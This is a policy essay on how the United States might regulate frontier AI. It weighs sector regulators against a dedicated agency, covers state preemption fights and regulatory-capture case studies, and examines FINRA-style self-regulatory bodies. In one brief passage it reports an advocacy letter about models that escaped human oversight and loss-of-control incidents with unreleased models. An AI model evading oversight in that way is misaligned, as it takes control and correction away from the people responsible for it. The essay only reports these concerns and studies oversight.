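Most of the harm AI does depends on where people use it. A model that invents a reference is a nuisance in a student essay but a danger in a dosing chart. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that contain AI, and it knows far more about dosing charts than a new AI agency would. Existing laws also apply to AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said, "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." Existing agencies already have inspectors and decades of court rulings behind them.

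A new agency would also create a boundary with every existing one. Given the disputes over car loans and student loans, it is reasonable to ask how many more would follow if an AI regulator could second-guess the FDA, bank supervisors and the Federal Aviation Administration.

In a white paper of March 2023, the British government set out five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It created no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. In February 2024 it gave regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans.

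The government also conceded then that the approach might not suit the most capable general-purpose models. Existing law mostly applies to the organisations that use a model, and they may be badly placed to find or reduce risks that come from the model itself. The Labour government elected that July promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it relies on developers' cooperation. Britain has therefore left the uses of AI to its sector regulators and accepted in principle that the most capable models need additional rules, but it has been slow to introduce them.

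### The case for a dedicated regulator

Sector law usually begins to apply when somebody sells or uses a product, but a frontier model can be dangerous earlier. A model still in testing has no patients, borrowers or passengers, so no sector regulator has a reason to investigate. Yet it may already be able to break into computer systems, and the developer's staff may already be using it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about models that had escaped human oversight and about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

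Release can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A regulator that wants to prevent any resulting harm has to act before release.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* accepts Khan's point but replies that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914 and that separate decisions by sector agencies do not add up to a national policy. This part of the argument is weaker, because old statutes with broad wording have covered many new products, and few people would want a national AI policy to override the FDA's judgement about a medical device. The earlier point about unreleased models is much harder to answer, because more money or staff would not give sector regulators authority over a model that nobody in their sector uses.

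### Access, first action and the final word

The two cases are compatible if a dedicated regulator examines the model and sector regulators examine its uses. Whether this division works depends on which agencies have access to an unreleased model, which can act first, and who settles disagreements between them.

The clearest reason for a dedicated body is access to developers' records. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would give this access to independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the government. They could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The office's summary lists no similar right for sector regulators. A simple addition would be to require that test results bearing on medicine,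 for example, go to the FDA.

Under the bill, the Secretary's emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would know whose order to obey, and one slow agency could not hold up everyone, as it could with the power lines. But if the Secretary were wrong, or reluctant to offend a developer, no other federal agency could restrict the model on that ground. Congress could keep one decision-maker and still let other agencies force a decision by requiring the Secretary to answer a sector regulator's formal request within a few days and publish the reasons.

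Agencies that disagree can also end up in court. According to the law professor Catherine Sharkey, judges can then divide the shared jurisdiction into separate domains or ask the other agencies for their views before ruling (Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection*). Either approach takes months or years, which is too slow for a decision about a model's release.

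The president can settle disputes between agencies faster, and more completely since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the heads of formerly independent commissions must now worry about dismissal too. That should make stalemates like the one over single-stock futures less likely. It also makes overlapping federal authority a weaker safeguard against inaction, since a president who wants no action against a developer can tell all the agencies the same thing. State regulators are the most protected from that kind of pressure.

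### The fight over state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. State agencies are still working out how to enforce them. California generally allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours, so a developer could face two deadlines for the same incident. Developers rightly point out that they train a model once for all states, so if fifty states wrote different rules on training, the strictest would in effect apply everywhere.

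Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, would remove that problem. Its supporters first tried to put a long moratorium on state AI rules in a budget bill, without offering a federal regulator in exchange. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Republicans were trying again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

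The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft of 4 June 2026, paired preemption with federal duties for developers. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but spared laws on their use. Mollenkamp reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two main sponsors, described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards. The draft would also have blocked a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, although that law isn't about catastrophic risk.

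House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling". Other critics doubted that the bill could keep development and use separate. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm in children, for example, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the rule regulates development.

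The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office published in July, draws the line differently. It would bar states from regulating transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It expressly preserves general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and laws protecting minors. The training-data law would therefore probably survive, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the clause's stated targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and seek penalties. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the summary of the July bill mentions no expiry.

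In Dodd-Frank, Congress made the CFPB's rules a minimum. States may give consumers more protection, and their attorneys general may enforce the bureau's rules. In 2004, before the financial crisis, the Comptroller of the Currency had instead exempted national banks from many state lending laws, including laws against predatory mortgages, without replacing them with anything as strict. How much this added to the crisis is disputed, because other lenders made many of the worst loans.

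In its September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for a federal floor that lets states go further. A ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules, is easier to defend if the federal regulator does its job, but it might not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If preemption began on the day of enactment, states could not regulate these risks and there might be no federal rules either, as happened with swaps after 2000. Congress could prevent this by starting preemption only when the federal rules take effect, and by suspending it if the regulator stops enforcing them.

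Any bill the new Congress passes in 2027 must also get past the president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. The threat also puts the administration in a strong position to demand preemption in return for a signature.

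## How industry influence takes hold, and which designs resist it

If a federal AI regulator displaces state laws, the companies it supervises would need to win over only one agency, and no state could step in if they succeeded. Critics on the left and right predict that the companies would succeed, and call this capture. The term needs a strict definition because people use it for almost any regulatory decision they dislike.

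### A definition that can be tested

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

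In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

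The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter has suggested in the online publication ProMarket that the purposes Congress wrote into the statute can stand in for it. Under Romney's 2024 bill, for example, the office would have judged whether a model made an attacker more dangerous than they would be without it. If the office raised its estimate of what attackers can do without AI, more models would pass. That would be a correction if new evidence about attackers prompted it. But it would start to look like capture if developers had pressed for the change without new evidence and the office kept making such concessions.

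Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when Congress would do better to abolish the policy or start again. They describe a further kind, "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened, whereas older theories assumed that companies wanted strict rules to keep out rivals.

Companies can gain influence over an agency when its officials depend on them for information, hope to work for them later, or come to share their outlook, or when the agency needs their fees. Congress can also create a conflict of interest by telling one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate it.

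### Promoting an industry while policing it

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. The conflict between these duties became public in a dispute over emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the core. The AEC kept licensing reactors under interim standards, and at hearings in 1972 and 1973 some of the government's own scientists said they doubted the calculations behind those standards.

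Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Its research and promotion went to a new agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and its licensing and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, along with most of the regulatory staff. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. Reactor safety improved in the following decades, but the accident also brought stricter training and inspection, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the split.

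The Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department bureau founded in 1982, had an even stronger reason to favour its industry, because it inspected oil companies' offshore rigs while also leasing tracts to them and collecting billions of dollars a year from them for the Treasury. In the 1990s it considered requiring every operator to run a formal safety management programme, but left the programmes voluntary after the industry objected. In 2010 the department's inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts such as hunting trips from the industry, and that one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

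On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Many people blamed capture, but Christopher Carrigan argued in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book that the bureau had largely done what Congress and successive presidents wanted, which was to produce more oil and revenue. If so, the case does not meet the third part of the definition of capture, because policy would have favoured drilling even without the companies' lobbying.

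By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the bureau's work among three new bodies, one to collect revenue, one to sell leases and one to enforce safety. Inspectors hired from industry could not do work involving their former employers for two years, and the safety programme became mandatory. But in 2016 the GAO reported that the safety bureau still investigated incidents under policies from before the spill. No spill of that size has happened since, but the old bureau also operated for 28 years before it had one.

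Both reforms removed an agency's own stake in the industry's growth. The 2026 AI bills would partly recreate that stake by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The officials judging a frontier model would work for a Secretary who is also trying to sell American technology abroad. Congress could place the regulator elsewhere, or it could choose Commerce but keep the department's trade officials out of testing decisions and require the Secretary to publish any instruction to the regulator.

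### Fees from banks that could leave

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, which could switch to another supervisor by changing their charters. The OTS gained a large fee payer this way in 2007, when the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to it. According to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), Countrywide's previous regulators had been scrutinising its property appraisals and raising concerns about a risky kind of mortgage.

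Washington Mutual, the largest bank the OTS supervised, supplied as much as 15 percent of the agency's fee income between 2003 and 2008, according to the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Over roughly the same years, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the agency rated it 2, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), until early 2008. That September it became the largest bank ever to fail in the United States.

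The fees are a plausible reason for this patience, but officials who shared the industry's belief that banks needed fewer rules could have gone easy on them without a financial reason. In 2003 the director of the OTS, James Gilleran, posed with a chainsaw and a group of banking lobbyists beside a stack of regulations.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS, which closed the following year, and made it harder for a bank under a serious enforcement order to change its charter. These changes removed the easiest way to escape a strict regulator, although banks can still choose between federal and state charters. Because the changes came with the act's other reforms, their separate effect on supervision is very hard to measure.

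Under the levy worked out earlier, each of the six equal payers would supply a slightly larger share of an AI regulator's income than Washington Mutual did of the OTS's. A developer could not take its fee to another regulator, but it could take its fee to another assessor if developers were allowed to choose and pay their own.

### The same bank under two examiners

Comparing lenient and strict regulators is hard because banks choose who supervises them. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks, many of which federal and state examiners took turns examining under a 1994 law, usually every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for smaller ones. The schedule determined who examined a bank, regardless of its condition. The researchers compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

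Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, making 62 percent of the downgrades but only 45 percent of the upgrades. Switching a bank from a state examiner to a federal one worsened its rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government's bailout money.

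The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. Local unemployment mattered most, and the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* adds that differences in agencies' resources explained some of the gap. A state examiner who spares a weak bank during a local recession may be thinking about its borrowers and employees. This costs the public money if the bank later fails, but it is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, and a ban on taking bank jobs would not have prevented it.

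The study is limited to banks that scored 1 or 2 at their latest examination, most of them small. Before the rotation, banks faced both federal and state examiners in every period, and supervision was tougher. Alternating reduced paperwork but let the lenient examiner weaken the strict one's work. If Congress shares AI oversight between federal and state officials, letting both see every test result would be safer than having them alternate.

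### Borrowed expertise at the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended on industry in a different way. It has never employed enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, while a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

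Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The first version could move the tail only a little, but Boeing later made it about four times as powerful. The FAA had left much of the detailed safety assessment to Boeing, and key agency officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

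A dual mandate can't explain this, because Congress had removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after an earlier crash. The agency still depended on Boeing's knowledge. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress passed a law encouraging it only weeks before the first crash. House investigators later found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. Of the four cases here, this one has the best evidence that a company deliberately pushed for a weaker regulator. But that evidence doesn't establish that Boeing intended the FAA to miss this particular flaw.

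In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as this software, gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who act for it, and prohibited companies from interfering with their work. In 2024 an expert panel set up under that law found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. In January of that year, a fuselage panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The accident resulted from a factory error and did not test the new certification rules, but investigators again faulted the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

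An AI regulator would also have to rely on expertise from the companies it supervises, though the 737 MAX case suggests this reliance should have limits. The regulator could itself test whatever is new or most dangerous in a model, and require the developer to report any later change that would alter the results. It would need enough of its own specialists to notice when a report is wrong.

### Jobs after office

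Many regulators later work for the companies they regulated, or for those companies' lawyers, a pattern known as the revolving door. An official who wants such a job might go easy on a future employer. But the employer may be looking for skill, which an official can show by winning difficult cases.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two possibilities on lawyers at the SEC. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether criminal proceedings followed, and by whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They could not use wins and losses, since 93 percent of the cases settled.

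SEC lawyers who moved to firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while in government, which is the opposite of what capture predicts. Compared with lawyers whose new firms were in the middle of the range of specialisation, those whose firms were in the upper quarter had worked on cases with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. But some outcomes were weaker among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

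The study examines cases only after the SEC has sued, so it could not detect a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), objected that the researchers had seen only "a sliver" of the agency's work. POGO found that from 2001 to 2010, more than 400 former SEC employees filed nearly 2,000 disclosure forms about their later work. These counts show how common the moves were, but not what the officials did before leaving.

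The evidence of favouritism is clearer for patent examiners. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests lower quality. One reason for the difference may be that a patent examiner works mostly alone on applications that few outsiders read, while an SEC trial lawyer faces a judge and an opponent in public.

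Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, reached a similar view of the SEC. They found that colleagues and superiors review most staff work at several levels, which leaves little room for favours. They saw more danger among the senior officials who decide which questions the agency will ask. Those officials may be influenced even if they aren't thinking about a future job. Another article in ProMarket notes that SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers and hardly ever with lawyers who sue on behalf of investors, so they may pick up the defence lawyers' scepticism towards investor lawsuits.

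Long bans on industry work make most sense for an AI regulator's head and for whoever decides what to test. For the engineers who run the tests, a second reviewer and published results would prevent most favours and put off fewer recruits than a long ban.

### How AI companies influence policy

Frontier AI combines several of these risks because it has a handful of very large developers and few outside experts. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the scarcest resource for any oversight body is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, because expertise has increasingly moved into companies. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* was published before these companies mattered, but other researchers have since applied the idea of capture to them.

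For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and advocacy groups, and most were in the United States. The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
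| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Officials' regard for executives' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Companies set the agenda partly by choosing what gets debated. One former congressional staffer said that they prefer to argue over technical details, where they hold the data, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Two experts separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have benefited the company.

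Most interviewees worried that AI regulation would be too weak or would never arrive. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues chose the interviewees partly by referral and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the counts reflect what informed outsiders suspected and do not measure how much influence companies had.

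Later evidence is mixed. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles about the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances of 27 patterns they associate with capture. The most common involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation". A company that makes this argument in public is lobbying, and may be right, so the count does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. *AI companies' policy advocacy*, a September 2025 forum post, found AI companies supporting federal preemption of state laws even without an adequate federal framework. That comes closer to corrosive capture, though the companies have not won preemption.

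*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantive comments submitted to federal agencies on 40 AI-related notices, using a language model to extract every source the commenters cited. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material.

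Companies probably have less influence through public comments than through private meetings, which leave no such record, and through the widely cited research they help to produce. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies, including Meta. Academic researchers also often need companies' computing power to study large models.

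Wei and colleagues recommend paying for expertise in government and civil society, training ethics officers to recognise AI companies' conflicts of interest, and bringing in outside groups before officials draft a rule. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would do much on its own. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping industry money away from the people who define "safe". They would also have the same agreements cover companies' funding and multiyear access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that companies could not quietly withdraw either one.

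### When the regulator is too cautious

An agency can also harm the public by blocking things that would have helped people. A careful FDA official has a reason to wait, because approving a dangerous drug leads to identifiable victims and congressional hearings, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter drug law that followed thalidomide had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, although other economists attributed much of the decline to other causes.

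The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no permit to build a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. Slowing demand for electricity and high interest rates explain much of that gap, because they led utilities to stop applying. But Congress thought the commission had become too cautious, and in 2024 it ordered the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

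The same problem is worse for frontier AI because many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds security flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the attackers who exploit them. Blocking its release for six months would deprive both groups of that help, unless the attackers already had an equally good tool.

Pressure for such delays can also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, doctors, media companies and many others. These groups could press a regulator to restrict AI tutoring or legal advice in the name of safety. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that interests other than the regulated industry can capture an agency. A narrow mandate is a good defence, because an office that may consider only weapons and cyber attacks, as in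 Romney's bill, has no power to protect lawyers from competition.

Efforts to prevent capture can also cut off contact that a regulator needs. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that the word "capture" stigmatises close relations between agencies and industry and hides their benefits. A regulator's engineers who never talk to developers will write tests that miss what models can do or that block harmless models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hurried AI laws may themselves expose the public to capture, because lawmakers who know little about AI will turn to the dominant companies for advice.

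Most of the safeguards against industry influence would not correct an overcautious regulator, and some would make it more cautious. A statute could require the agency to explain each refusal as fully as each approval, naming the useful work it expects to delay. It could also have outside reviewers check every two years whether models comparable to those the agency refused or delayed had caused the feared harm when released elsewhere. Congress would have grounds to loosen the tests if they usually had not, while evidence of harm would make it harder for companies to blame delays on timid officials.

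## A private rule-making body under government supervision

A self-regulatory organisation lets an industry write and enforce its own rules while a government agency supervises. This relies on industry expertise much more openly than the FAA did when it used Boeing's engineers to check Boeing's aircraft. Several of the most influential AI proposals of 2026 copy one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

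### How FINRA works under the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit corporation with its own rulebook, examiners and prosecutors. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. Members fund FINRA, mainly through fees on their revenue, trading and staff.

A FINRA rule usually begins as a staff draft, which firms and the public can comment on. If the board approves the rule, FINRA files it with the SEC, which takes comments again before approving or rejecting it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA examiners inspect firms' records, and a firm that contests a charge gets a hearing before a FINRA panel. The firm can then appeal to a second FINRA body, to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

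Public governors hold 12 of the board's 23 seats, industry governors hold 10, and the chief executive holds the other. According to FINRA, the public governors may have no material business relationship with a brokerage, and member firms elect some of the industry governors. *FINRA Governance Review*, published by PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, argues that the industry has substantial control despite the public majority. The current chair is the chief operating officer of Raymond James, a large brokerage (InvestmentNews' *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

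The public majority may not last. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The public would then hold between 41.7 and 47.4 percent of the seats, not counting the chief executive's. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) traces the present arrangement to a 1996 SEC enforcement case against FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then owned the Nasdaq stock market. Two finance professors had noticed that dealers in most of the big Nasdaq stocks they studied avoided certain prices, which kept the dealers' profit on each trade high. The SEC found that the association had failed to police the dealers and that the dealers had too much influence over it.

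FINRA argues that the conflict ended when the association sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that industry governors bring useful expertise. Whatever the SEC decides, an AI statute that relies on a public majority should require it. If only the bylaws require it, the body can ask a sympathetic supervisor to remove the requirement.

### The grid's regulator and the auditors' regulator

Congress has used the same basic arrangement for the power grid and, in a more governmental form, for the accountants who audit public companies.

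| | FINRA | North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | SEC |
| Who chooses the board | The board itself and member firms | A committee of members, which elects trustees independent of the industry | The SEC |
| Who pays | Brokerages | Electricity suppliers, and so their customers | Public companies and brokerages, but not audit firms as such |
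| What the supervisor can do to a rule | Approve, reject or change it | Approve it or send it back | Approve, reject or change it |

NERC's standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A 2005 law made them binding. Industry experts still draft the standards, and the industry votes on them before they go to NERC's trustees and then to FERC.

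The accounting profession lost more of its independence. Before 2002 the large audit firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review weeks after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the PCAOB. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be accountants.

The PCAOB is legally a private corporation, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government. The SEC could dismiss a board member only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for cause. The Court held, five to four, that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. It struck down the board members' protection and kept the rest of the law.

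Since then, the board's leadership has changed with the party in power. The SEC replaced all five members in 2017, removed the chairman in 2021 and asked the next chair to resign in 2025. That year House Republicans tried to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC through the budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision couldn't be included in a bill passed by simple majority. A private board appointed by a government agency is therefore not much better protected from politics than the agency itself.

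### Missed frauds, light penalties and uneven speed

FINRA missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff ran his through an investment advisory business mostly outside FINRA's authority, but a committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that examiners of his brokerage had failed to pursue some suspicious facts. The committee found worse failures in the case of Allen Stanford, whose fraud reached about $7 billion. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA's predecessor credible warnings about the certificates of deposit that Stanford's brokerage sold. Staff dropped the matter, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities.

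The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997 and that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff. These cases are weak evidence that a private regulator is worse than a public one, but better evidence that a narrow remit gives staff a reason to drop a warning. That would matter for an AI body that could consider only listed threats.

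Penalties have often been mild. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied FINRA's public records from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and many of those who lost their jobs found work at other member firms. At the PCAOB, POGO counted 18 enforcement cases against the four largest American audit firms or their staff in the board's first 16 years, although inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits. The board later became tougher, and in 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million over cheating on training exams.

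Supporters of such bodies stress their speed, but the record is mixed. After attackers shot at a California electricity substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard about six months later. But after a freeze shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest in 2011, NERC settled for voluntary guidance on preparing plants for the cold. FERC approved binding requirements in August 2021, six months after a second freeze killed more than 200 people in Texas.

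FINRA's ordinary rules also take time. Its board approved a proposal on remote inspections in June 2026, drawing on comments from a 2025 notice, and the proposal still had to go to the SEC (FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026)). Another FINRA proposal, on how firms underwrite securities, reached the SEC on 22 January 2026, and the SEC was still considering it on 23 April. The PCAOB adopted the profession's old auditing standards as a stopgap in 2003, and many were still in force twenty years later. NERC's two cases suggest that an industry can write a rule quickly when its supervisor sets a deadline, but may not do so without one.

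### From Google's framework to a stalled executive order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. As Thomas recounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal oversight that month. Google's proposed a body called "FARO", with a structure copied from FINRA.

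Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed with an essay on 14 July calling for a standards body of independent technical experts. The body would be supervised by the federal government, and the industry would provide money and computing power. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. According to Nguyen and colleagues, taking part would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of selling in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

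Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would answer to the SEC (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Technology and finance companies would help set the standards. 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the body's tests and the SEC's role were still undecided. It also lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised Hassabis's plan. These rivals may support a regulator because they want clear rules or because they expect lenient ones.

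Over the summer the administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead signed a one-page accord that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The standards are voluntary, and Trump said the same day that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

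On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Clayton knows the FINRA model well because he chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, and he was chair when the SEC replaced the whole PCAOB in 2017. But by early December the White House had announced no self-regulatory organisation for AI.

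Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, and one has acted on its own initiative. On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced that it had filed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require yearly independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies (Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026)). This route needs no new statute, but an exchange has no power over developers that don't use it.

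### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law graduate who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, published the most detailed plan on 30 July. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations would have to join. The supervisor would control that threshold and could replace it with a capability test, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them.

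Thomas would put the supervisor in the Commerce Department and build it around CAISI's model testers. The SEC knows how to oversee such bodies, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

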